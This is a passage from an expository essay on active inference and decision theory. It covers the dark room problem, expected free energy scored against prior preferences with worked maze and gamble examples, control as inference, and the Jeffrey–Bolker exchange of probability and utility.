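One could object that the low precision is just a tolerable flaw, like a watch losing ten seconds a day. Wiese replies that a more accurate watch would be no worse, whereas accurate precision estimates would stop people from moving, or would require the very precise predictions that made Brown and colleagues' simulated agent delusional. The reply seems good if the rest of the theory is right.

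Premise 3 is easier to dispute. Precision may only control how much influence a signal has, in which case it doesn't represent anything about the signal and can't be false. Wiese answers that the brain turns the signals down without switching them off, so people can still feel how hard they are pressing. But a volume knob does the same, and nobody thinks a radio at low volume misrepresents the broadcast. Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends predictive theories of the brain, suggested to Wiese that lowering precision might be a way of directing attention. Wiese accepts that attention is not a representation, but says the theory's model of attention still contains precision estimates, which are representations.

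Both interpretations of precision make it hard to explain action with beliefs alone. If precision is a belief about reliability, that belief has to be false whenever the brain starts a movement. If it is only a control setting, something other than a belief determines whether a prediction leads to action.

### The dark room

If organisms minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there, where nothing unexpected would happen? *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. Suppose an animal gives darkness a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among 50 lit scenes. The sensations in a dark room never vary, so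 their entropy is 0, but each moment there has a surprise of $-\ln 0.001$, about 6.9. The scenes outside vary, but each has a surprise of only about 3.9. This animal will therefore leave the room, although one that evolved in caves will stay because it expects darkness.

This answers the puzzle as stated, but it makes behaviour depend entirely on what the agent expects. The theorist Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier trying to see the blob's edges, one does nothing, one wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag, and one recognises an elephant and flees. If any behaviour minimises surprise under some model, the principle alone predicts very little. Friston accepts that the principle is partly a tautology, as he thinks natural selection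 is, but says it also explains why organisms need perception. Clark doubts that it can explain everything important about how a particular creature came to expect what it does.

*What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2016) argues that the proposed solutions to the dark room problem either fail to match real behaviour or require too much computation, and that the free energy principle avoids the problem only as a highly idealised model. In a passage quoted in *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020), Klein rejects one obvious solution, that hunger would drive the animal out, because hunger is easy to predict. Someone lying in the dark could foresee getting hungrier and hungrier and then dying.

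Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that organisms keep predicting healthy blood sugar even in a famine, rather than neutrally predicting hunger. Hunger then produces a prediction error that only food removes, so the animal leaves the room. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone reply that people would still want to leave even if a drip and a thermostat in the room met all their bodily needs. A defender can say that people also predict seeing friends and going for walks, but Sun and Firestone object that these predictions count as optimistic only because people want those things. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* similarly objects that an agent that liked dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" when it stayed in one.

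The objection that optimistic predictions are really desires is partly about wording, since a defender could drop the word "optimistic" and speak only of predictions that evolution or learning has made very precise. The harder problem is that one could then explain any behaviour by adding a suitable prediction, such as that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that explaining behaviour by desires is no more informative, as when we say that people give to charity because they want to. They add that their theory makes definite predictions once someone has specified the creature's body, surroundings and initial expectations. This reply is fair but limited. Friston and colleagues knew what the mountain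 car expected before they tested it, but nobody has a comparable list of expectations for a person in a dark room.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, reply that leaving the room may reduce errors in the long run, because an agent that explores learns to predict better. Their agent minimises *expected free energy*, which the later version of active inference uses to score plans. Curiosity explains some departures but probably not all. Sun and Firestone mention people who reread a favourite poem, and a dying patient who finally takes a long-planned trip.

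Active inference also has to explain why an agent acts on a mismatch instead of revising its prediction. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that precise predictions of bodily sensations are especially suited to producing movement, and that the agent also learns when to act and when to revise. This helps with another of Sun and Firestone's cases, in which someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much and asks her friends to stop her. If predictions cause their own fulfilment, hers should make her drink more. A defender can reply that a general forecast about the evening contains no precise predictions about her arm, so it never reaches the spinal cord. But when she pushes the glass away, a prediction of that movement does reach the spinal cord. The theory has to explain why her brain made that prediction precise instead of a prediction of lifting the glass, whereas a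 Humean can explain it by saying that she wants to stay sober.

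## Active inference with prior preferences: scoring plans against a wished-for distribution

A woman who predicts that she will drink too much may still prefer a sober evening. An agent that stores its goal as a prediction cannot easily represent both, because one prediction would contradict the other. From 2015 onwards, Friston's group developed a version of active inference that represents predictions and preferences separately. The agent uses a model to predict the outcomes of each plan it considers. It also has a *prior preference*, a probability distribution that gives good outcomes high probability and bad ones low probability. It tends to choose the plan whose predicted outcomes best fit this distribution.

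The forecasts no longer have to be optimistic. A hungry rat can predict correctly that it will stay hungry if it sits still. Sitting still then scores badly, because the preferred distribution gives hunger a low probability. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), the agent minimises variational free energy to estimate the state of the world, as before, and separately minimises expected free energy to choose a plan.

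### The parts of the model

A plan here is a fixed sequence of actions. Most researchers in the field call it a "policy", although, unlike a policy in reinforcement learning, it does not respond to what happens along the way. The agent scores a plan using three tables, labelled A, B and C.

A gives the probability of each observation in each state. For the woman looking at the sky,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

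where the columns stand for wet and dry mornings and the rows for dark clouds and a clear sky. B gives the probability of each next state after each action. If she opens her umbrella, B moves her from "uncovered" to "covered" but leaves the weather alone. C is the preferred distribution. A designer who starts from rewards can set $C(o) \propto \exp(r(o))$, so that an outcome worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as probable in C.

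The agent can learn A and B from experience, but someone generally has to specify C in advance, as Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. Some versions let the agent learn C too.

Each plan $\pi$ gets an expected free energy, $G(\pi)$, and lower is better. A *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{\exp(-G(\pi))}{\sum_{\pi'} \exp(-G(\pi'))} .$$

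### Two ways to divide the score

Write $Q$ for the agent's forecasts under a plan. The score compares the forecast of the hidden state with an altered model, $\tilde P$, in which observations have their preferred probabilities:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde P(o, s \mid \pi)\right], \qquad \tilde P(o, s \mid \pi) = C(o)\, Q(s \mid o, \pi) .$$

The average is over the states and observations that the agent really expects, not the ones it prefers. Putting the second equation into the first gives

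$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(Q(s \mid o, \pi) \,\|\, Q(s \mid \pi)\big)\right] .$$

The first average is the plan's *pragmatic value*. If C comes from rewards, this is the mean reward minus a constant. The second is its *epistemic value*, or expected information gain, which measures how far the observation is likely to shift the agent's estimate of the hidden state. Both count in a plan's favour. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* applies the same two terms to a taster deciding whether to swirl the glass before sniffing again. Swirling may bring out an aroma the taster likes and may also help identify the wine.

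Bayes's rule allows another division. Since $Q(s \mid \pi)/Q(s \mid o, \pi)$ equals $Q(o \mid \pi)/P(o \mid s)$, the same score is

$$G(\pi) = D\big(Q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, C(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}\left[H\big(P(o \mid s)\big)\right] .$$

*Risk* is the divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones. The other term, *ambiguity*, is the agent's average uncertainty about what it will observe even if it knows the state. A barometer that swings at random has high ambiguity.

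Some researchers define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) defines risk this way, and the two divisions are then no longer exactly equal.

### A maze with a cue

The standard demonstration is a T-shaped maze, described in *Generalised free energy and active inference*. One arm contains a reward and another contains nothing, which the agent dislikes. A third arm always holds a cue that shows where the reward is, and the cue is neither good nor bad.

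Suppose food is worth 2, an empty arm −2 and the cue 0. Suppose also that the arm the cue indicates has food nine times in ten, and the opposite arm one time in ten. At first, the agent thinks the cue is equally likely to indicate either arm.

If it goes straight to the left arm, its average reward is 0. Finding food there would raise the probability that left is the good side from 0.5 to 0.9, and the expected information gain is 0.37. Visiting the cue also has a reward of 0, but it shows for certain which side is good, for a gain of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The cue therefore has the better score.

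Once the cue has pointed left, the agent has nothing more to learn about which side is good, so a second look at the cue is worth nothing. The left arm is now worth $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.6$ and the right arm −1.6, so the agent goes left for the food.

Sajid and colleagues simulated three agents in such a maze. The agent that minimised expected free energy sought information to reach its goal. The agent that maximised expected utility pursued the reward without using the cue, and the one that maximised information gain explored as an end in itself.

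This comparison is a little unfair to expected utility, because the agents choose among fixed sequences of moves. "Cue, then left" has an average reward of 0, like every other sequence in the example above. If an expected-utility agent could instead plan to visit the cue and then go where the cue pointed, it would expect a reward of 1.6 from its second move. It would visit the cue to get food, even without a bonus for information.

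The epistemic term also rewards useless information. If the model included a question unrelated to food, with two equally likely answers, a cue that settled it would also score 0.69, and the agent would sacrifice up to 0.69 units of reward to see it. In *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, Ortega and Braun (2015) instead interpret such terms as reflecting the resources needed to process information rather than a preference for exploring.

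### Why the agent prefers Gamble

In the two-option example, the possible outcomes are 0, 1 and 3. With $C \propto \exp(r)$, their preferred probabilities are 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. Suppose the agent sees the outcome directly, so that there is no ambiguity and the score is just the risk:

$$G(\text{Safe}) = \ln \frac{1}{0.114} \approx 2.17,$$
$$G(\text{Gamble}) = 0.25 \ln \frac{0.25}{0.844} + 0.75 \ln \frac{0.75}{0.042} \approx 1.86 .$$

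Gamble has the lower score, and the softmax gives it a probability of 0.58. An agent that always takes the most probable action would always gamble.

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) write the risk as the expected surprise of the outcomes under C minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. This split explains the result. Safe has an expected surprise of 2.17 and no entropy, so its risk is 2.17. Gamble has a higher expected surprise, 2.42, but subtracting its entropy of 0.56 gives a lower risk, 1.86. Scored by expected log-preference alone, Safe would win by 0.25, equal to its advantage in mean reward.

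"Risk" is therefore a misleading name here, since the option with the uncertain payoff has less of it. Risk falls as an option's outcome probabilities get closer to C, which is spread over three outcomes. A guaranteed 3 would have a risk of 0.17. A lottery that paid 0, 1 and 3 with the probabilities in C would have a risk of zero, so the agent would prefer the lottery, even though it pays nothing about one time in 24 and averages only 2.65.

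Matching the preferred distribution is the right aim for some goals. A radio station owner who wants 70% jazz and 30% blues would not be happy with jazz all day. But a reward function that ranks 3 above 1 gives no reason to aim for an occasional 1.

The preference for Gamble also depends on how the designer models the gamble. The calculation above treats winning and losing as two states of the world, which the observation reveals. Suppose the model instead has a single state, "gambled", and treats the payoff as noise in what the agent observes. The odds are the same, so the risk is still 1.86, but there is now also an ambiguity of 0.56. The total is 2.42, and the probability of Gamble falls to 0.44. The agent in the first model gambles partly to find out whether it will win, but the second model has no hidden fact to find out.

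Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, draw attention to this dependence. They also compare several ways of combining a desired distribution with a model, using one action with a certain outcome and one with random outcomes. The same methods give the following results for Safe and Gamble:

| Method | Probability of Gamble |
|---|---|
| Draw a target outcome from C, then infer the action | 0.89 |
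| Multiply C into the model, then infer the action | 0.68 |
| Expected free energy, with winning and losing as states | 0.58 |
| Expected free energy, with the payoff as noise | 0.44 |
| Expected log-preference alone | 0.44 |

The method in the first row doesn't account for how achievable the target is. It usually draws a 3, which only Gamble can produce. Gottwald and Braun show that the method in the second row, which some researchers also call active inference, is a special case of control as inference. It gives the same 0.68 as exact inference because it contains the same mistake about luck.

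They argue that the mathematics of inference does not determine which method to use. The designer has to decide whether the agent should match the desired distribution or only reach outcomes that are probable under it. This seems to be a choice about the agent's goal, which the distribution alone does not specify.

### A goal in the prior or in the likelihood

An agent that uses control as inference with the odds held fixed is indifferent between Gamble and Steady, but one that minimises expected free energy, with winning and losing as states, chooses Gamble 64% of the time. Both objectives include an entropy bonus, which applies to the agent's actions in control as inference and to the results of those actions in expected free energy.

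Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, trace such differences to where each framework puts the goal. Control as inference puts it in the likelihood of the optimality variable. Active inference changes the prior probabilities of the observations instead, without adding an optimality variable.

Bayes's rule connects the two:

$$\ln P(o \mid s) = \ln P(o) + \ln \frac{P(s \mid o)}{P(s)} .$$

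The last term, averaged over what the agent expects to observe, is the information gain. Moving the goal from the likelihood to the prior therefore adds it to the objective. Millidge and colleagues conclude that active inference explores by seeking informative observations, whereas control as inference explores only by varying its actions at random. They also built a version of active inference with the goal in the likelihood, and recovered the objective of control as inference for fully observed environments. This is good evidence that the difference comes from where the goal is placed, not from the theory of the brain behind active inference.

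The text mistakenly gives the preferred distribution as $\ln \tilde p \propto e^{r}$, but the argument requires $\tilde p \propto e^{r}$, without the logarithm. Taken literally, the printed formula makes the log-preferences for $r = 0$, 1 and 3 proportional to 1, 2.7 and 20.1, and Gamble would then score higher than Safe even on expected log-preference.

They also draw the philosophical conclusion that control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world separate from the agent's goals, while active inference has a biased model that predicts that the agent's preferences will come true. The description of active inference is correct for $\tilde P$, but it seems less true of the agent as a whole. The forecasts $Q$ come from A and B, and C affects only how the agent scores them. With a different C, the rat would make the same predictions about what follows from pressing the lever, but it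 might stop pressing it.

Torresan and colleagues describe the risk as a contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent. This clearly separates belief from desire, as Humeans do. C has the form of a belief, since it is a probability distribution over observations, but the agent uses it as a shopper uses a shopping list, choosing actions that it expects will make its observations match C.

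### Where the score comes from

The attraction of active inference was that perception and action would both follow from minimising free energy. If C is a separate ingredient, the choice of score at least ought to follow from that principle. The usual argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reconstruct roughly as follows:

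1. Everything about an organism changes so as to minimise free energy, including whatever determines its plans.
2. If the organism did not expect to choose plans that minimise free energy in the future, it would choose other plans, and so would not be minimising free energy after all.
3. It must therefore expect to choose plans that minimise future free energy.
4. The free energy of a plan's future is its expected free energy.

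They object to the last step. Variational free energy depends on the agent's estimate of the state *after* an observation. The natural way to extend it into the future is to average it over the observations that the agent might make, using the estimate it would have after each one. Expected free energy uses the estimate from *before* the observation instead. The two quantities differ by exactly the expected information gain:

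$$G(\pi) = \text{free energy of the future} - \text{expected information gain} .$$

Curiosity therefore comes from the extra term subtracted in the definition of $G$, not from minimising free energy into the future. Millidge and colleagues argue that the natural extension of free energy to the future even discourages exploration, because it penalises large changes of estimate. Whether it does so depends on how the goal is encoded. If the goal is a distribution over observations, as C is, and inference is exact, the information terms cancel and leave only the expected log-preference. An agent that scores plans this way is indifferent to information for its own sake, and it ranks Safe above Gamble.

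Variational free energy is never lower than surprise, so an agent that reduces it limits its surprise. Expected free energy offers no such guarantee because, with accurate inference, it is never higher than expected surprise. For example, Gamble has lower expected free energy than Safe (1.86 against 2.17) but higher expected surprise.

As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires, with a separate model for each. This keeps the information-gain term and has a clear rationale. With exact inference, it also gives Gamble the same score, 1.86, whether the luck lies in the state or in the observation. Unfortunately, the agent then prefers Gamble in both cases.

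Sajid and colleagues later tried to derive expected free energy as a bound after all. Their derivation assumes that a plan's prior log-probability corresponds to the information it would provide. The result may well follow from this assumption, but the assumption already contains the preference for information that critics wanted explained. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) places expected free energy within a physical theory of the paths that systems follow through time. One term measures how plausible it is for a given kind of system to pursue a certain path. Researchers usually interpret this term as expected reward, which is contestable because a creature's typical behavior need not match its goals.

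Gottwald and Braun also find that active inference in practice departs from the principle of minimising a single free energy. Expected free energy depends on the agent's current estimates of future states. If the agent adjusted those estimates to minimise one total free energy, the objective would change too, and it would no longer be clear what the minimisation achieved. Most implementations ignore this dependence and minimise one quantity for perception and another for action. In a simple grid world, an agent that ignores the dependence can behave very differently from one that accounts for it.

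This weakens the claim that an organism must minimise expected free energy just by existing, though Millidge and colleagues themselves say it doesn't make expected free energy a bad objective. Without that claim, we have to judge expected free energy by the behaviour it produces, as we would any other objective.

### When the agent maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues worked out when that behaviour maximises reward. They write the preferred distribution as $C \propto \exp(\beta r)$, where a larger $\beta$ concentrates more of the probability on the best outcomes. It is the inverse of the temperature in control as inference, so the two can be compared directly:

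| $\beta$ | Temperature | Gamble, expected free energy | Gamble, control as inference with odds held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The entropy bonus for Gamble stays at 0.56 while Safe's reward advantage grows with $\beta$, so Safe becomes better once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.25. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as $\beta$ grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent chooses the one with the most varied future states. In partly hidden environments, it chooses the tied plan that best combines this variety with clear observations. These results assume that the agent knows how the environment works and that its inference is exact.

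The standard scheme is guaranteed to act optimally only on one-step tasks. It can fail on longer ones because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose one door leads with equal probability to a red room or a blue room. The left button gives a reward of 1 in the red room, the right button gives 1 in the blue room, and the wrong button gives nothing. A second door leads to a certain reward of 0.6. "First door, then left" and "first door, then right" each average 0.5, so with a large $\beta$ the standard agent chooses the second door. Its plans don't account for the fact that it will see the room's colour before it has to press a button.

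A newer scheme called *sophisticated inference* corrects this. It scores each action by assuming that the agent will choose its next action based on where it ends up. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of steps, this scheme agrees with *backward induction*, the standard method of working back from the last decision, as $\beta$ goes to infinity. They expect it to vastly outperform the standard scheme on most reward-seeking tasks, though practical versions use approximate inference and may perform worse than the theorem implies.

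They report that studies of reward-collecting tasks have often found active inference comparable to reinforcement learning or better, with the clearest advantages in environments that keep changing. They also say it is an open question whether active inference can scale to the more complex problems that reinforcement learning handles.

### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Da Costa and colleagues' theorems apply when C is extremely concentrated and the agent already knows its environment. Torresan and colleagues tested how the choice of C affects an agent that still has to learn. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right. It can see where it is but doesn't know at first where each action leads. Each episode lasts four moves, with four possible actions at each move, so there are $4^4 = 256$ plans, of which only six reach the goal.

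They varied C in two ways. A *hard* goal puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a *soft* goal spreads it according to each square's distance from the target. With *goal shaping*, each step has its own preferred distribution, so that together they mark out a route. Without it, the agent uses the same distribution at every step. They trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes:

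| Goal | With shaping | Without shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | All ten agents succeed from episode 8 onwards | Slower to learn, with a drop in success around episode 50 |
| Soft | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout | Slower to learn, with a larger drop around episode 50 |

After recovering from the drop, at least 60% of the unshaped agents reached the goal in most episodes. Without shaping, agents with soft goals reached the target 15% of the time and agents with hard goals 14.2%, a difference too small to conclude much from with ten agents of each kind.

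Oddly, the agents get worse after they have begun to succeed. Torresan and colleagues explain this by the same feature of risk that favours Gamble. An agent that has rarely tried a plan is unsure where it leads, so its forecast is spread over many squares. This forecast is closer to a concentrated preference than a confident forecast of the wrong square would be.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a hard goal gives the target square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The risk for a step is 0.08 if the agent is certain it will be on the target, 4.61 if it is certain it will be on some other square, and only 1.91 if it considers all nine squares equally likely. A familiar plan that reaches the target on the last of four moves spends three moves on other squares, for a total risk of 13.9. A four-move plan about which the agent knows nothing has a total risk of only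 7.6, so the agent has a reason to abandon a route that it knows will work.

With goal shaping, each square on the familiar route is the preferred one at the right moment, and the total falls to 0.33. Soft goals help by reducing the penalty for passing through squares near the target.

Two other parts of the method limited the damage. The agents also judged plans by variational free energy, which penalizes plans with very uncertain results. And they added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with each action and took the action with the highest total, rather than simply following the most probable plan. Six good plans that began with the same action could therefore outweigh a bad plan that scored better than any of them.

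The preference for uncertain plans is partly useful. When the agent tries an unfamiliar plan, it learns where the plan leads, which removes the uncertainty that made the plan attractive. Agents without shaping eventually discovered all six routes, while those with shaping mostly kept to one and learned less about the rest of the grid. The agents with shaping might do worse if something blocked their route, though the experiment did not test this. The bonus for Gamble never fades, because its outcome depends on chance and stays uncertain however often the agent tries it.

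Torresan and colleagues accept that specifying C is effectively designing a reward function. They compare hard goals to sparse rewards, soft goals to dense rewards, and goal shaping to *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds rewards for intermediate steps. The best agents in their experiment succeeded because someone had already worked out a route to the target and written it into C.

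## Whether probability and utility can be exchanged without changing any choice

A designer can turn rewards into a preferred distribution and back again, so it may seem not to matter whether a goal is written as a utility (how good an outcome is) or a probability. Expected utility multiplies the two, so a 0.25 chance of an outcome with utility 3 contributes 0.75, as does a 0.5 chance of one with utility 1.5. An observer who sees an agent choose Safe over Gamble can't tell whether the agent thinks the prize is unlikely or doesn't value it much.

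Observing more choices usually shows which combination of probability and utility an agent has. If we offer the agent either the prize itself or a guaranteed payoff worth 2, it will take the prize if it values the prize at 3 and the payoff if it values the prize at 1.5. But in one well-known version of decision theory, probabilities and utilities can be adjusted together without changing any choice.

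### The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation

In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent ranks propositions, such as "I choose Gamble" or "it rains", and the utility of a proposition is the utility the agent expects if it is true. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives the example of a swim with friends. The utility of the swim is the average of the utilities of swimming with and without cramp, weighted by their probabilities. The utility of swimming with cramp is in turn a weighted average over drowning and not drowning. Every utility in Jeffrey's theory therefore depends on some probabilities.

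The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if an agent's ranking meets certain conditions, some probability $P$ and utility $U$ represent it. In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967), he also discusses how far the ranking fixes them. Other pairs represent the same ranking, and they all have the form

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\big(c\,U(A) + d\big), \qquad U'(A) = \frac{a\,U(A) + b}{c\,U(A) + d},$$

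where $ad - bc > 0$, the factor $cU(A) + d$ is positive for every proposition $A$, and the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take the two-option example, and suppose the agent initially thinks it equally likely to choose either option. Multiply the probability of each possible world by $1 + u$, where $u$ is its utility, rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and divide each utility by $1 + u$:

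| World | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pays 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Gamble pays 3 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Gamble pays 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The chance of winning given Gamble rises from 0.25 to $0.27/0.47$, or about 0.57. Gamble is now worth $0.57 \times 0.75$, about 0.43, and Safe is worth 0.5, so the agent still picks Safe. It now assigns a higher probability to winning the gamble, but a smaller difference in utility between a prize of 3 and a prize of 1.

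*Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex* (Demski, 2018) shows geometrically why this works. It draws each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose vertical length is its probability times its utility, so the arrow's slope is the utility. Safe goes 0.5 across and 0.5 up, and Gamble goes 0.5 across and 0.375 up. To combine two propositions that can't both be true, we add their arrows. The transformation above moves the tip of every arrow to the right by the arrow's height, which makes upward slopes gentler but leaves the steepest one steepest. Demski credits the picture to Scott Garrabrant and an earlier form of the observation to Vladimir Nesov.

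If an arrow points down steeply enough, the slide pushes it past the vertical axis and gives it a negative probability. This happens to an outcome with a utility of −2, because $1 + u$ is then −1. A smaller coefficient of $u$, as in $1 + 0.1u$, works for all utilities above −10. But if utility has no lower limit, any positive coefficient makes some probabilities negative, and if it has no upper limit, any negative coefficient does. As Broome explains, an agent whose utilities have no limit in either direction therefore has unique probabilities, since the coefficient must be zero.

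With utilities between 0 and 3, we can give Gamble any chance of winning strictly between 0 and 1 by changing the coefficient. For example, a factor of $1 - 0.2u$ gives a pessimistic agent that assigns a 12% chance to winning but values the prize at 7.5. For this agent, Gamble is worth 0.88 and Safe is worth 1.25.

The transformation preserves the relative probabilities of propositions with the same utility. For example, if the agent doesn't care how a fair coin lands, heads and tails remain equally likely. The agent's choices therefore leave the relative probabilities of two propositions undetermined only if it prefers one to the other.

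### Why Savage's agents have unique probabilities

Leonard Savage's older theory removes this freedom. It treats an act as assigning an outcome to each possible state of the world, and it assumes that an outcome is equally good in every state and that the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. To find out how likely an agent thinks Gamble is to pay, we could let it choose between winning a prize if Gamble would pay and winning the same prize if a spinner stops in the marked part of its dial. We then adjust the marked part until the agent doesn't mind which bet it gets. Since the prize is worth the same either way, the marked fraction of the dial is the agent's probability that Gamble would pay.

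The transformed agent breaks the rule that states don't depend on acts. Originally, the chance that Gamble would pay was 0.25 whichever option the agent chose. After the transformation, it is 0.57 if the agent gambles and still 0.25 if it plays safe, so choosing Gamble is now evidence that gambling would pay. In Demski's example of a traveller choosing between two paths, the transformation likewise makes the choice evidence about which world the traveller is in, although the traveller still takes the same path. Demski admits that this is weird, but thinks it is cheating for Savage's axioms to exclude it.

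This complaint has some merit. Savage's agents have to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including a bet that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, even though a coin toss can't affect the weather. Jeffrey's agents only have to rank things they think might happen.

But Jeffrey's theory has a well-known problem with acts that are evidence of something they don't cause. Broome describes a game between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. In Jeffrey's theory, being nice has the higher utility because it is evidence that the other twin will be nice too. Most people think this is a mistake, since each twin gets more by being nasty whatever the other does. Broome accepts the objection but thinks the theory still gives a good account of how welcome news would be.

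The difficulty matters here because the exchange can change the choices of an agent that ignores the evidence its own choices provide. The pessimist's overall probability that Gamble would pay, averaged over both options, is 0.18. If it uses that figure instead of 0.12, the probability given that it gambles, Gamble is worth $0.18 \times 7.5$, or about 1.36, compared with 1.25 for Safe. The exchange is therefore undetectable only if the agent treats its own choices as evidence, as Jeffrey's agents do.

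Savage's result also depends on the assumption that an outcome is equally good in every state. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1% chance of a fire, and a pound would be worth twice as much to her after a fire as it is now. She will pay up to about 2p for each pound of insurance. So will someone who values a pound equally in both cases but thinks the chance of a fire is 2%. A commenter on Demski's post points out that people who price financial derivatives routinely use probabilities adjusted in this way. They can use these probabilities without mistaking them for forecasts, just as an insurer can look up how many houses actually burn down.

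### Return as a log-probability

In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) place the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation in a wider framework. They describe a decision problem by the probability of each trajectory, its return, and the rule that combines these into a single score, usually an average. They show how to trade any two of these against each other while holding the third fixed, and call the trade between probability and return *object duality*.

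The simplest exchange swaps the returns and the probabilities. Returns in the two-option example are 1, 3 and 0, which add up to 4. Dividing them by 4 gives 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which become the probabilities of the three worlds. The original probabilities, multiplied by 4, become the returns. If the agent gambles, the new returns are 0, 1 and 3, and the expected return is $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$. If it plays safe, they are 4, 0 and 0, and the expected return is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. Both expected returns are the same as before the swap.

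A subtler exchange multiplies each probability by some function of its return and divides the return by the same function. This preserves the ranking of policies if the function is positive for every return and is a straight line with a positive constant term, such as $1 + u$. An exponential doesn't generally preserve it. Gamble and Steady both have a mean reward of 0.75, but after the exchange with $e^u$, Steady's mean is 0.35 and Gamble's is 0.13. Exact control as inference, which ranks Gamble above Steady, also multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the reward, but it doesn't change the rewards to compensate.

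Rosas and colleagues also rewrite the return itself as the logarithm of a probability, an idea they trace to Pedro Ortega and Naftali Tishby and to John Wentworth. If $u_i$ is the return of outcome $i$ and $p_i$ its probability under the agent's plan, then

$$\sum_i p_i u_i = \sum_i p_i \log q_i + \log Z, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{u_i}.$$

Since $Z$ is the same for every plan, maximising expected return is equivalent to maximising the average of $\log q$. Wentworth puts this in terms of description length. An efficient code uses short strings for probable outcomes, and the best code for $q$ uses $-\log_2 q_i$ bits for outcome $i$. Maximising expected return therefore means minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in that code. A payoff of 3 takes 0.25 bits, a payoff of 1 takes 3.13 and a payoff of 0 takes 4.57. Safe takes 3.13 bits and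 Gamble takes 3.49 on average, so the agent picks Safe.

The expected description length is the entropy of the outcome plus its divergence from $q$. An agent that minimises only the divergence prefers Gamble, as the version of active inference with prior preferences does. Wentworth suggests making the entropy equal for every plan by including all the sources of chance in the description, whether or not the agent's plan uses them. In the two-option example, we would record whether Gamble would have paid even when the agent chooses Safe. Both options then have an entropy of 0.81 bits (0.56 in natural logarithms). If $q$ treats the two recorded results as equally likely, whatever the payoff, the divergence is 3.32 bits for Safe and 3.68 for Gamble, so an agent that minimises only the divergence now correctly chooses Safe.

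This construction is mathematically useful, but it doesn't turn the goal into a belief. Like the preferred distribution in active inference, $q$ only scores outcomes, and the forecast is still $p$. The code gives good outcomes short strings because someone designed it that way, and those outcomes may be neither likely nor simple. The construction also fails for some goals. If each extra paperclip is worth 1 and there is no limit to the number of paperclips, $Z$ is infinite and $q$ doesn't exist.

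Rosas and colleagues say that object duality covers the part of expected free energy in active inference that rewards preferred outcomes, but not the bonus for information, which is a separate term. They regard their framework as neutral between active inference and ordinary reinforcement learning. They also say it is outside the framework's scope to settle whether all perception and action in living things reduces to inference.

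The remaining two trades involve the rule for combining probabilities and returns. For example, a cautious agent might score each option by the average of its worst half of outcomes. It would give Gamble a score of 0, and so would an agent that used the ordinary average but was certain it would lose. An observer may therefore be unable to tell caution from pessimism, even before asking whether a choice reflects belief or desire.

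### From "indistinguishable" to "not distinct"

One might conclude from all this that the difference between belief and desire isn't real:

1. For any agent with a probability and a utility, a different pair would produce all the same choices.
2. If two descriptions of an agent agree about all its choices, nothing makes one of them right and the other wrong.
3. So nothing makes it the case that one part of the agent is its beliefs and another its desires.

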